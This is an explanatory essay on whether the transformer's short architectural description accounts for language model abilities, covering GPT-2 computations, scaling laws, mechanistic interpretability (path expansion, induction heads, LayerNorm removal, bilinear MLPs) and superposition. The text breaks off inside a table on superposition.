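# Does the simplicity of the transformer explain what language models can do?

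## What is simple about a transformer, and what could that simplicity explain?

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly every large language model. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, as a system for translating between languages. Their version had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. OpenAI's GPT models keep only the decoder. Such a model only takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To produce an essay or a program, a computer repeats that step, each time using the probabilities to choose a piece and add it to the text.

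A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of its computations, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. A programmer can write the transformer's architecture in a few hundred lines of code, yet models that use it write working software and prove theorems. Concluding that these models must be easy to analyse, or that the simplicity is the reason for their ability, confuses the architecture with the weights.

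### One token through GPT-2

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019, has 12 layers and a width of 768, so it represents each piece of text as a list of 768 numbers. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the whole GPT-2 computation, with few enough steps to follow one by one.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a table called the embedding matrix holds a column of 768 learned numbers for each one. The model looks up the token's column and adds a second learned column for the token's position in the text, because the attention formula contains nothing about word order. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer adds its output to.

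Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention is the operation by which a position draws information from other positions. The layer begins by normalising a copy of the vector, which means subtracting the mean of the 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. This keeps the numbers in a steady range. Learned matrices then turn the normalised vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Earlier positions have keys and values of their own. The inner product of the current query with the key at position $t$ sets how much that position counts, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

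$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query, 64 in GPT-2 small. If three positions have inner products of 16, 8 and 0, dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the three values get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the average. Later positions get a share of exactly zero, so training can use every position in a text at once without giving the model the tokens it must predict.

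GPT-2 small runs 12 of these operations (called heads) side by side in each layer, with separate matrices for each. One more matrix mixes their results back into 768 numbers, and the layer adds them to the residual stream. Then comes the MLP, a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. It normalises again, expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed curve that lets large positive numbers through and pushes most negative ones to near zero, and shrinks the result back to 768. The layer adds that to the stream too. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, a paper about choosing training settings, has a one-line formula for a whole layer, which leaves out the normalisation (*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) writes MHA for attention with many heads):

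$$X^{\ell} = X^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MHA}(X^{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(X^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MHA}(X^{\ell-1})\big)$$

After the twelfth layer, the only remaining steps are to normalise once more, multiply by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and turn the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula.

Phuong and Hutter write the pseudocode for all this, including training and text generation, in fewer than 50 lines. They compare it with a C implementation of about 2,000 lines. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* is a runnable version in 200 lines of plain Python, including the gradient calculation and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). He describes the rest as "just efficiency". That is true of the algorithm, but nobody could train a large model without the efficiency.

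### The code is short and the weights are not

The number of weights follows from the width. In each layer, attention needs four matrices of 768 by 768 (for queries, keys, values and the final mixing). The MLP needs two of 768 by 3,072, which together hold as many weights as eight of the attention matrices. So a layer has about $12 \times 768^2$ weights, or 7.1 million, and twelve layers have 84.9 million. The embedding matrix, which GPT-2 reuses as the unembedding matrix, adds $50{,}257 \times 768$, or 38.6 million. With the position table and some small items, the total is 124.4 million.

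Karpathy's script follows the same formula. Its model has one layer of width 16 and trains on 32,000 first names, one letter per token, according to a summary of his post, The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026). The layer has $12 \times 16^2 = 3{,}072$ weights and the tables have 1,120, which add up to the 4,192 given in the summary. GPT-2 small has almost the same design but about 30,000 times as many weights.

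At 16 bits each, GPT-2 small's weights take up about 250 megabytes, while the script takes up a few kilobytes. Anyone who runs the same code on the same data with the same random seed gets the same weights, so a description of the model could leave the weights out. But it would then have to include the data, which is larger than the weights. Either way, very little of what distinguishes a trained model from other possible networks is in the code.

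### What the models of 2026 have added

Vaswani's design has changed less than one might expect. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning writer, notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025) that models from 2024 and 2025 still closely resemble GPT-2. He also keeps a gallery of architecture diagrams, mostly of models with published weights. The developers of those models have mainly changed the computing resources needed to run the two parts of a layer.

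Mixture-of-experts is the main change to the MLP. Developers replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and add a router, a small learned function that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them. This lets a model store more without doing more arithmetic per token. DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 routed experts per layer and uses eight of them for a given token, plus one that is always on. Raschka reports that 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for each token. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, activates 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, about 3 per cent, according to DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Smaller models tend to activate a larger share of their weights. Raschka gives 17.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

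Attention has changed more, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. The model compares every token with every earlier one, so a million tokens mean about 500 billion comparisons per head per layer, and it must keep all the keys and values in memory. One remedy is to have several heads share the same keys and values. Another is to compress them, as DeepSeek-V4 does by merging neighbouring keys and values into single entries. In some layers, each query uses only some of the merged entries. In others, each entry combines more tokens, and the query uses all the entries. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of a million tokens, the model does 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor and stores 10 per cent as much key and value data.

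Linear attention is the more radical remedy, since it stops storing keys and values one by one. It keeps a single matrix $W$ of fixed size, however long the text, and edits it at each token. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for one popular variety, Kimi Delta Attention. In slightly simpler notation:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W D + \beta\,(v - W D k)\,k^{\top}$$

The memory currently returns the value $WDk$ for the key $k$. The rule compares this with the true value $v$ and corrects a fraction $\beta$ of the error. $D$ makes old contents fade, at a different rate for each dimension of the key. But a matrix of fixed size can hold only so much, so storing later tokens makes recall of earlier ones less accurate.

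Developers therefore rarely use linear attention alone. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three linear layers for each layer of full attention (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Other hybrids pair the linear layers with attention over a sliding window of recent tokens, which keeps the memory constant (*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, 2026).

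Counts from the gallery give some idea of how far this has gone. Among 138 entries, Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, finds only four that use the classic form of attention with many heads, and one of the four is a version of GPT-2. In 32 entries there are linear-attention or other recurrent layers. But only a single entry, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention at all. (The gallery has several entries for some model families and reflects Raschka's choice of what to include, so these are not market shares.)

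Even the residual stream has changed. DeepSeek-V4 widens it into several parallel copies, and each layer learns how to mix them under a constraint that stops signals from growing as they pass upwards. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also splits 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 each. The original 2017 transformer had an encoder and a decoder too, but the new encoder is causal, so no position in it draws on later ones.

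DeepSeek still calls V4 a transformer, which seems reasonable. Tokens go through an embedding, layers alternate between moving information across positions and processing each position separately, each layer adds to a running vector, and the output is a probability for every token. The description has grown, perhaps from one page to several, but it is still tiny compared with V4-Pro's weights, which would fill most of a terabyte even at four bits each.

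### Loss, compute and scaling laws

The usual measure of how much any of this matters is loss, the average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave the token that came next a probability $p$, the error is $-\ln p$, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The name generator has 27 possible tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of $\ln 27 = 3.30$, which is about where the untrained model starts. The Daily Compress reports a loss of about 2.37 after 1,000 training steps. Since $e^{2.37} \approx 10.7$, the trained model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 11 tokens instead of 27. Lower loss usually goes with more ability, but loss is an average over all tokens, so a model can lower it without getting better at a particular task.

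Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A good approximation is 6 times parameters times tokens: a multiplication and an addition per weight to make the prediction, and about twice that to work out the corrections. Training GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens would take $6 \times 1.24\times10^{8} \times 10^{10}$, or about $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model only the active weights count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which with 49 billion active weights makes roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP. Had all 1.6 trillion weights been active, the figure would be 33 times higher. (The approximation leaves out the comparisons inside attention, which matter for long texts.)

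A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, parameters or data grow. It usually has the form of a power law:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is compute, and $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. With the invented values $E = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a model with a loss of 2.70 at $10^{20}$ FLOP has a reducible loss of 1.00. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by $10^{-0.05} = 0.89$, so the total loss falls to 2.59. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.49. Halving the original reducible part would take $2^{20}$ times the original compute, or about a million times as much.

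Because these curves are so flat, even important differences in loss between two methods look tiny. Researchers therefore often convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better method reduces the compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needs $10^{20}$ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.70 and a new one needs $2\times10^{19}$, the gain is 5. On the curve above, using the full $10^{20}$ FLOP on the new method would lower the loss to 2.62, so a fivefold gain corresponds to a difference in loss of only 0.08.

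The gain need not be constant, though. Suppose two methods have the same loss floor and reach the same loss at $10^{18}$ FLOP, but the reducible loss falls with compute with exponent 0.05 for one and 0.06 for the other. The gain is then about 2.5 when the better method uses $10^{20}$ FLOP and about 16 when it uses $10^{24}$. If the transformer's gain varies in this way, a single number for it would need to specify the amount of compute.

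### Three things "simple" can mean

So far "simple" has meant that the architecture has a short description. People also use the word to describe which solutions a learner prefers. Any finite set of examples fits many rules. After 01010101, for example, nothing in the data rules out a 1. An inductive bias makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and a simplicity bias makes it prefer functions with short descriptions, such as "alternate". Sometimes "simple" describes the algorithm that a trained model ends up with. A network that adds two-digit numbers might have stored a table of all 10,000 sums, or it might add digit by digit and carry. Only the second method is simple in a way that would help someone understand the model.

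None of these properties implies the others. A lookup table has about the shortest architecture there is (return whatever is in the entry for this input), but it learns a list as long as its training data. It has no simplicity bias, since filling in one entry doesn't change the others. A learner with a strong simplicity bias would also end up with a list if it were trained on a telephone directory, because no short rule connects names to numbers. That complexity comes from the data, and no choice of architecture would remove it.

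These kinds of simplicity would also explain different things. Because the transformer has a short description, an analyst can know every operation before training starts, but not what those operations will compute with the trained weights. If transformers have a bias towards simplicity, it would help explain why a network large enough to memorise its training text also does well on new text. A simple learned algorithm would make it possible to understand how a trained model works, but researchers have to check for one separately for each ability.

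### Compared with what?

To explain why a language model has an ability, we have to compare it with a model that lacks the ability, and the explanation depends on which model we compare it with.

The trained name generator has a loss of 2.37, and an untrained copy has a loss of 3.3. Both run the same 200 lines of code, so the difference comes from the weights, and ultimately from the training data. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) studies models in which only the embedding and unembedding are trained, while the inner layers keep their random starting values. Comparing such a model with a fully trained one isolates what training the inner layers adds.

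The LSTM, the recurrent network that led language modelling before the transformer, reads text one token at a time. If an LSTM and a transformer were trained by the same procedure on the same text with the same compute, a gap in ability would point to the design. Experiments have measured this gap, but it would not show that the transformer did better because it is simple. An LSTM layer takes about six equations, so descriptions of the two designs are nearly the same length but contain different operations.

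Comparing two architectures under the same conditions is harder than it sounds. An LSTM has to process its tokens in order, so giving it equal compute is different from giving it equal hours on the same chips. Changing one component also tends to change something else. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of small models on exact retrieval, the task of returning a particular item from earlier in the input. A recurrent model with a memory of 64 numbers got 99.4 per cent wrong. With one layer of full attention added, the error fell to zero. This is a less clean case for the design than it looks, because the attention layer also added a memory that grows with the text and, as the paper points out, the two models did not have equal budgets.

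We also can't always say what percentage of an ability is due to the design, because the design's effect can depend on the data. In an invented example, an LSTM trained on poor data passes 10 per cent of a test. A transformer trained on the same data passes 20 per cent, as does an LSTM trained on good data, while a transformer trained on good data passes 60 per cent. Switching to a transformer therefore adds 10 points with poor data and 40 with good data. Of the 50 points gained by improving both design and data, each improvement alone accounts for 10, and the other 30 appear only when the two are combined. Real results may be no easier to divide.

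Comparing published models is a poor way to answer this. Raschka warns that their datasets and training techniques vary widely and often go undocumented, and Chen and colleagues make the same complaint. For example, in DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beats the larger V3.2 on most benchmarks, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits a more parameter-efficient design. That may well be correct, but V4 also had a new optimiser and a fresh training run on 32 trillion tokens, and comparing the finished models can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the architecture. Separating them requires training both designs from scratch with everything else held fixed.

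## What can be read off from the design of a transformer?

The transformer's short description gives an analyst one advantage. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the final vector at each position is a sum with a separate term for every component that added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic used this fact to build a method of analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Their aim was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights the algorithm it carries out, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

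"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" starts with models much simpler than GPT-2, which have at most two layers and use attention without MLPs. Its equations also ignore normalisation. With these simplifications, the model can be written as a sum of separate routes from the input tokens to the prediction, which an analyst can study one at a time.

### A model with no layers

Suppose a transformer has no layers at all, so that only the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ remain. Write the current token as $t$, a list of 50,257 numbers with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The scores for the next token, which researchers call logits, are then

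$$\text{logits} = W_U W_E\, t$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion in all. The output depends only on the current token, so this model predicts best when the entries match the logarithm of how often one token follows another (the bigram statistics of the text). The match can only be approximate, because the table is the product of two much thinner matrices.

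Every larger transformer contains the same term, because the token's own vector also passes straight along the residual stream to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues found that this term often helps with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack". GPT-2's design limits the term, because the embedding and unembedding share one matrix, which makes the table symmetric if we leave normalisation aside. The direct route therefore gives "Barack" after "Obama" the same score as "Obama" after "Barack", and the layers have to correct for this.

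### One layer of attention

Now add a layer with 12 heads. Let $A^h_{ij}$ be the share that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$ in its weighted average. Write $W_V^h$ for the matrix that makes the head's values, and $W_O^h$ for the head's slice of the matrix that mixes the heads' results. Multiplying everything by the unembedding gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\,t_j$$

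Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns the model from a product of layers into a sum of 13 terms, one for the direct route described earlier and one for the route through each head.

The matrix in brackets describes what a head does with a token once the head has attended to it, that is, given it a large share. It is another table of token pairs, with the attended token on one side and the possible next tokens on the other. Its core, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, is the head's output-value or OV matrix. The shares come from a different table. Before the exponential formula turns them into shares, the scores are (up to the division by $\sqrt{d}$)

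$$t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E\big)\, t_j$$

with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the matrices that make queries and keys. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the query-key or QK matrix. So the QK matrix determines which positions a head attends to, and the OV matrix determines how an attended token changes the prediction. The two are separable in a precise sense. If an analyst runs the model once, records all the shares and then holds them fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

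Each head therefore stores patterns over three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token and the next one, with any amount of text between the first two. In "keep … in mind", for example, a large QK entry makes "in" attend to "keep", and a large OV entry makes an attended "keep" raise the score of "mind".

This way of storing patterns has a predictable flaw. Suppose the same head also handles "keep … at bay". Then "at" must attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise the score of "bay". But the OV table doesn't depend on the current token, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in their one-layer models, although they say the examples they print are slightly cherry-picked. Such an error would look arbitrary from the outside,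 but the algebra shows why one head can't avoid it.

Most of the heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model copied earlier tokens, raising a token's score wherever it could plausibly come next. To count such heads automatically, the researchers looked at the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that a group of tokens raises its own scores. A random table would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying. The test is good evidence but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some individual token.

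### Two layers and the induction head

In a two-layer transformer, the second-layer heads compute their queries, keys and values from vectors that already include what the first layer added. With 12 heads in each layer, expanding the logits gives $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms: the direct route, 24 routes through a single head and 144 through a pair of heads. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the 144 pairs contributed little. The important interaction between the layers was that a first-layer head changed the keys of some second-layer heads, and so changed which positions they attended to.

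An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence that has occurred before. For example, if a text begins "plum rope seven plum" and is repeating itself, the next token should be "rope". Two attention heads are enough to produce that prediction.

1. A head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the position just before it. It copies that token's identity into the residual stream, in directions that don't interfere with the current token's own identity. The vector at "rope" now contains "rope" and also "the previous token was plum".
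2. At the second "plum", the induction head in the second layer makes a query from the current token. Its QK matrix compares the query with the part of each key that records the previous token. Only "rope" matches.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token at the matching position, so the score of "rope" goes up.

With an invented score of 6 for a match and 0 otherwise, the shares work out as follows.

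| Position | Token | Previous token, recorded by layer 1 | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | plum | start | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | rope | plum | 6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | seven | rope | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | plum | seven | 0 | 0.0025 |

In the algebra, step 2 is one term in the expansion of the second layer's attention scores:

$$t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E\big)\, t_{j-1}$$

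The index $j-1$ appears because the first-layer head has moved information forward by one position. A one-layer model has no such term. Its key at "rope" contains no information about the token before it, so a query for "plum" could match only "plum" itself.

Since this mechanism doesn't depend on which words usually go together, it should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places. The weights of these heads also fit the theory. Both the matching matrix in the formula above and the OV matrix had strongly positive eigenvalues, as matching and copying require. A software bug had distorted the original diagram of how the heads combine. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the main link,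 to the head that attends to the previous token, was unaffected.

Elhage and colleagues report that induction heads also form in much larger models, where they still build on a head that attends to the previous token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* notes that in large transformers the heads appear partway through training, at about the same time as an abrupt change in the loss. The two-layer design makes an induction head possible, but the model forms one through training on text with repetitions.

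### Where the expansion stops

Path expansion quickly becomes unwieldy as layers are added. An attention-only model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has $13^{12}$ routes, or about 23 trillion. The expansion may still be workable if only a few routes matter, as in the two-layer model, but real transformers also have two parts that the algebra can't split into routes.

The larger of these is the MLP, with two thirds of the layer weights in GPT-2 small. Each of the MLP's 3,072 intermediate numbers, which researchers call neurons, passes through a fixed curve. Applying the curve to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. The simplest kind of curve keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If one head contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Putting the two contributions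 through the curve separately would give 3 and 0, which total 3, so the neuron's output can't be divided into a separate share for each head.

Part of the method still works in transformers with MLPs. Path expansion gives the exact input to every neuron in the first MLP, and each neuron in the last MLP affects the logits linearly. To analyze what happens in between, one has to know what the neurons represent, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding out. They suspected superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Their method also can't fully explain the remaining third of the weights, because many attention heads take their input from MLPs or pass their output to them.

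Normalisation is a smaller obstacle. Most of it is linear, so an analyst can merge the learned scale and offset into the neighbouring matrices. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives conditions under which an analyst can also merge the subtraction of the mean exactly. That leaves the division by the standard deviation, which depends on everything in the stream.

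An invented example shows the problem this causes. Just before the final normalisation, one head has contributed 2 to a token's score and all other components have contributed 6. The standard deviation is 4, so the score is $8/4 = 2$, and the obvious credit for the head is $2/4 = 0.5$. But if the standard deviation without the head's output were 3, the score without it would be $6/3 = 2$. Removing the head would then leave the score unchanged, even though the first calculation credits it with 0.5.

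### Taking the normalisation out

If a component blocks the analysis, researchers can try to build a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for LayerNorm, GPT-2's type of normalisation, in all four sizes of the model, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the standard deviation in LayerNorm with a constant, its average over many tokens, which makes the operation linear. Replacing it in every LayerNorm at once breaks the model, so they changed one at a time and continued training after each change. They also added a penalty that kept the size of the residual stream similar across positions.

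The extra training complicates the comparison because it used OpenWebText, a dataset of web pages on which more training improves GPT-2 anyway. The altered GPT-2 XL has a lower loss there than the original (2.51 against 2.56). Baroni and colleagues therefore also trained control models, with LayerNorm left in, for the same number of steps. For OpenWebText, the table gives the increase in loss over these controls. For the filtered Pile dataset, it gives the increase over the original models, which had a lower loss there than the controls.

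| Model | Increase on OpenWebText | Increase on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling once training is over. They seem right that the model's abilities come mainly from other components, but the differences in loss are less trivial than they look. On the invented scaling curve of the previous section, recovering 0.025 at a loss of 2.70 would take about 1.6 times the compute, and recovering 0.067 would take about 3.7 times. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

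The altered models also differ from the originals in ways that an average loss can hide. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a mean loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, while the median barely changes. The mean is so high because, in a handful of sequences, the model gives almost no probability to the tokens that come next. All the altered models are overconfident to some degree. In GPT-2 Medium, a few neurons normally adjust how spread out the probabilities are, but they act through the final LayerNorm and have no effect without it.

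Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 Small easier to analyse. They first tried the calculation from the invented example above, which credits each head with its contribution divided by the current standard deviation. In the original model, it was off by an average of 49 per cent of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as the algebra guarantees. They then tried attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's internal state with the state from a different prompt. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm made these estimates inaccurate, but removing it did not improve them. The errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear parts.

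Later work has removed normalisation with less harm to performance. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies a model of GPT-2's scale that uses sparsemax, a modified attention formula that can give positions exactly zero attention. Replacing all 25 normalisations with fixed linear maps raised the model's loss by only 0.0087. But the replacement involved training on another 1.3 billion tokens, and the comparison is with the model before that training, so the increase over an equally trained control could be larger. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a less drastic method, which removes the normalisations inside the layers and can keep the one before the unembedding to hold the scale of the output steady. Keeping this last normalisation is awkward for an analyst, because it is the one that makes the credit for individual heads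 inexact.

All these models began training with normalisation. Whether a large model can do without it from the start is a separate question about training stability.

### Changing the MLP

Removing the MLPs would remove most of the model, so researchers have looked for a kind that is easier to analyse. Many current models already use a variant in which the layer computes two sets of numbers from its input $x$ and multiplies them together entry by entry:

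$$(Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed curve, and another matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. If we leave out $\sigma$, the layer is bilinear. Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and an analyst can write down the table of these weights exactly, without running the model on any text.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how to read such tables. For any output direction of interest, the table is a symmetric matrix $Q$, and its eigenvectors $e_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ split the output into separate squares:

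$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2$$

The simplest interesting case is a product of two inputs, which behaves like a logical "and":

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2$$

If only one input is present, with strength 1, the two squares cancel. If both are present, the first square is 1 and the second is 0. So an "and" appears as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size.

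Pearce and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a language model of about 33 million weights that they had trained on simple children's stories. One of the outputs reverses the sentiment of the expected next word after a negation such as "not". It depends on two kinds of input, a negation and a feature that favours negative words, and neither has much effect without the other. The table for this output has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. Using only those two, they could predict the strength of the output with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 where the output was strong. They say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but in larger models, with up to 335 million weights, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most of the outputs they examined.

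In a deep model, the method still can't start from the weights alone. Someone has to supply the output directions to examine. Pearce and colleagues got theirs from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to describe a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few recurring directions. Training these networks requires running the model on a lot of text.

After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear version of the small story model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the common design that keeps the curve. SwiGLU needed 6 per cent fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. But bilinear layers run faster, and after equal training time the difference in loss was only 0.001. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes a larger test, with models of 500 million weights in which attention is bilinear too and no longer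 contains an exponential formula. These models needed about 4 per cent more data to match the loss of the standard ones. Allowing for the caveats, the author guesses that they are somewhere between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better.

Both results concern models trained from scratch, and developers have so far kept the curve. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch and calls this the practical obstacle. Pearce and colleagues have some evidence that an existing model can be converted instead. They gradually flattened the curve in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, into a straight line during the first 120 million tokens of a 400-million-token training run. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than a control's, and the gap was still shrinking. They tried only one schedule, so a better one might leave a smaller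 gap.

Even a fully bilinear transformer doesn't reduce to a short formula. Each bilinear layer multiplies together outputs of the layer before it, so twelve in a row can produce terms with 4,096 factors. The full expansion is exact but too long to write out. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids expanding the expression by keeping it as separate layers and using them to compute properties of the whole network, such as its similarity to another network. An analyst may learn this way whether two models compute the same function without learning what that function is.

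### What holds for any weights

In a complete GPT-2, exactly as in the toy models, information can pass from one position to another only through an attention head, and only forwards, because MLPs and normalisation never mix positions. In GPT-2 small, a head can carry at most 64 independent numbers from a given position. Where a first-layer head attends depends only on each position's own token and its place in the text, so only heads in later layers can use a neighbouring token to determine where they attend. The architecture sets these limits, so they hold before training and for any dataset.

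An untrained two-layer model follows the same rules as a trained one but has no induction heads. Finding out what a particular model has learned requires reading its tables, which are enormous even where the algebra works perfectly. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a very large database, where it is clear how a query works but the contents are far too large for anyone to keep in mind. That model has 12 heads, each with a QK table and an OV table, and together these tables have about 60 billion entries.

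## Why are trained transformers still hard to understand?

An analyst would hope to replace tables of this size with something shorter. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives a general reason to doubt that this is possible for large trained networks.

"What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?" (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. The architecture, the objective (what training tries to improve) and the learning rule are all compact, and students learn them in an ordinary course. But training fills the weights with information about the world, and much of the world has no short description. The paper gives the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous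 song mentions red ones, and no general principle implies these facts. A network that performs as well as a person must contain a great many such facts, so a description short enough to grasp would leave most of them out and would perform worse.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything like this for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out others that would considerably improve a player's game. They also suggest a demanding test of understanding. With a good enough description of how trained networks work, we could write a strong Go program or image recogniser without training anything.

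The argument that trained networks have no short description is convincing for factual knowledge and less so for skills. It relies partly on evidence such as the difficulty of compressing image-recognition networks below about 100,000 parameters. Failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists, and Lillicrap and Kording leave open that someone may find one. We also may not need one. A telephone directory has no short description, but anyone can use it because each entry makes sense without the others.

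Perhaps an analyst can understand parts of a model even if the whole is incompressible. Lillicrap and Kording consider a version of this argument that compares brains to gases, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure while ignoring the individual atoms. They answer that atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and have a long history. They accept that a simplified model might help predict something narrow, such as eye movements, but not that it could do the brain's harder tasks.

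Some parts of networks do compress what they learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new examples right. Estimates of the network's internal complexity typically fall at that point, perhaps because a general rule has replaced the memorised examples. Another example is the induction head, which carries out a short algorithm. These cases show that training can produce compact parts, but not how much of a large model consists of them.

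### More features than dimensions

Even a part of the model with a short description can be hard to find. Looking at individual neurons is often not enough, because many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties such as the current text being French) than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

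Suppose a layer has only two numbers at each position and must store three features, French, code and poetry. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\,0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To read a feature, a later layer takes the inner product of the stored vector with the feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Stored vector | French | Code | Poetry |
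|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

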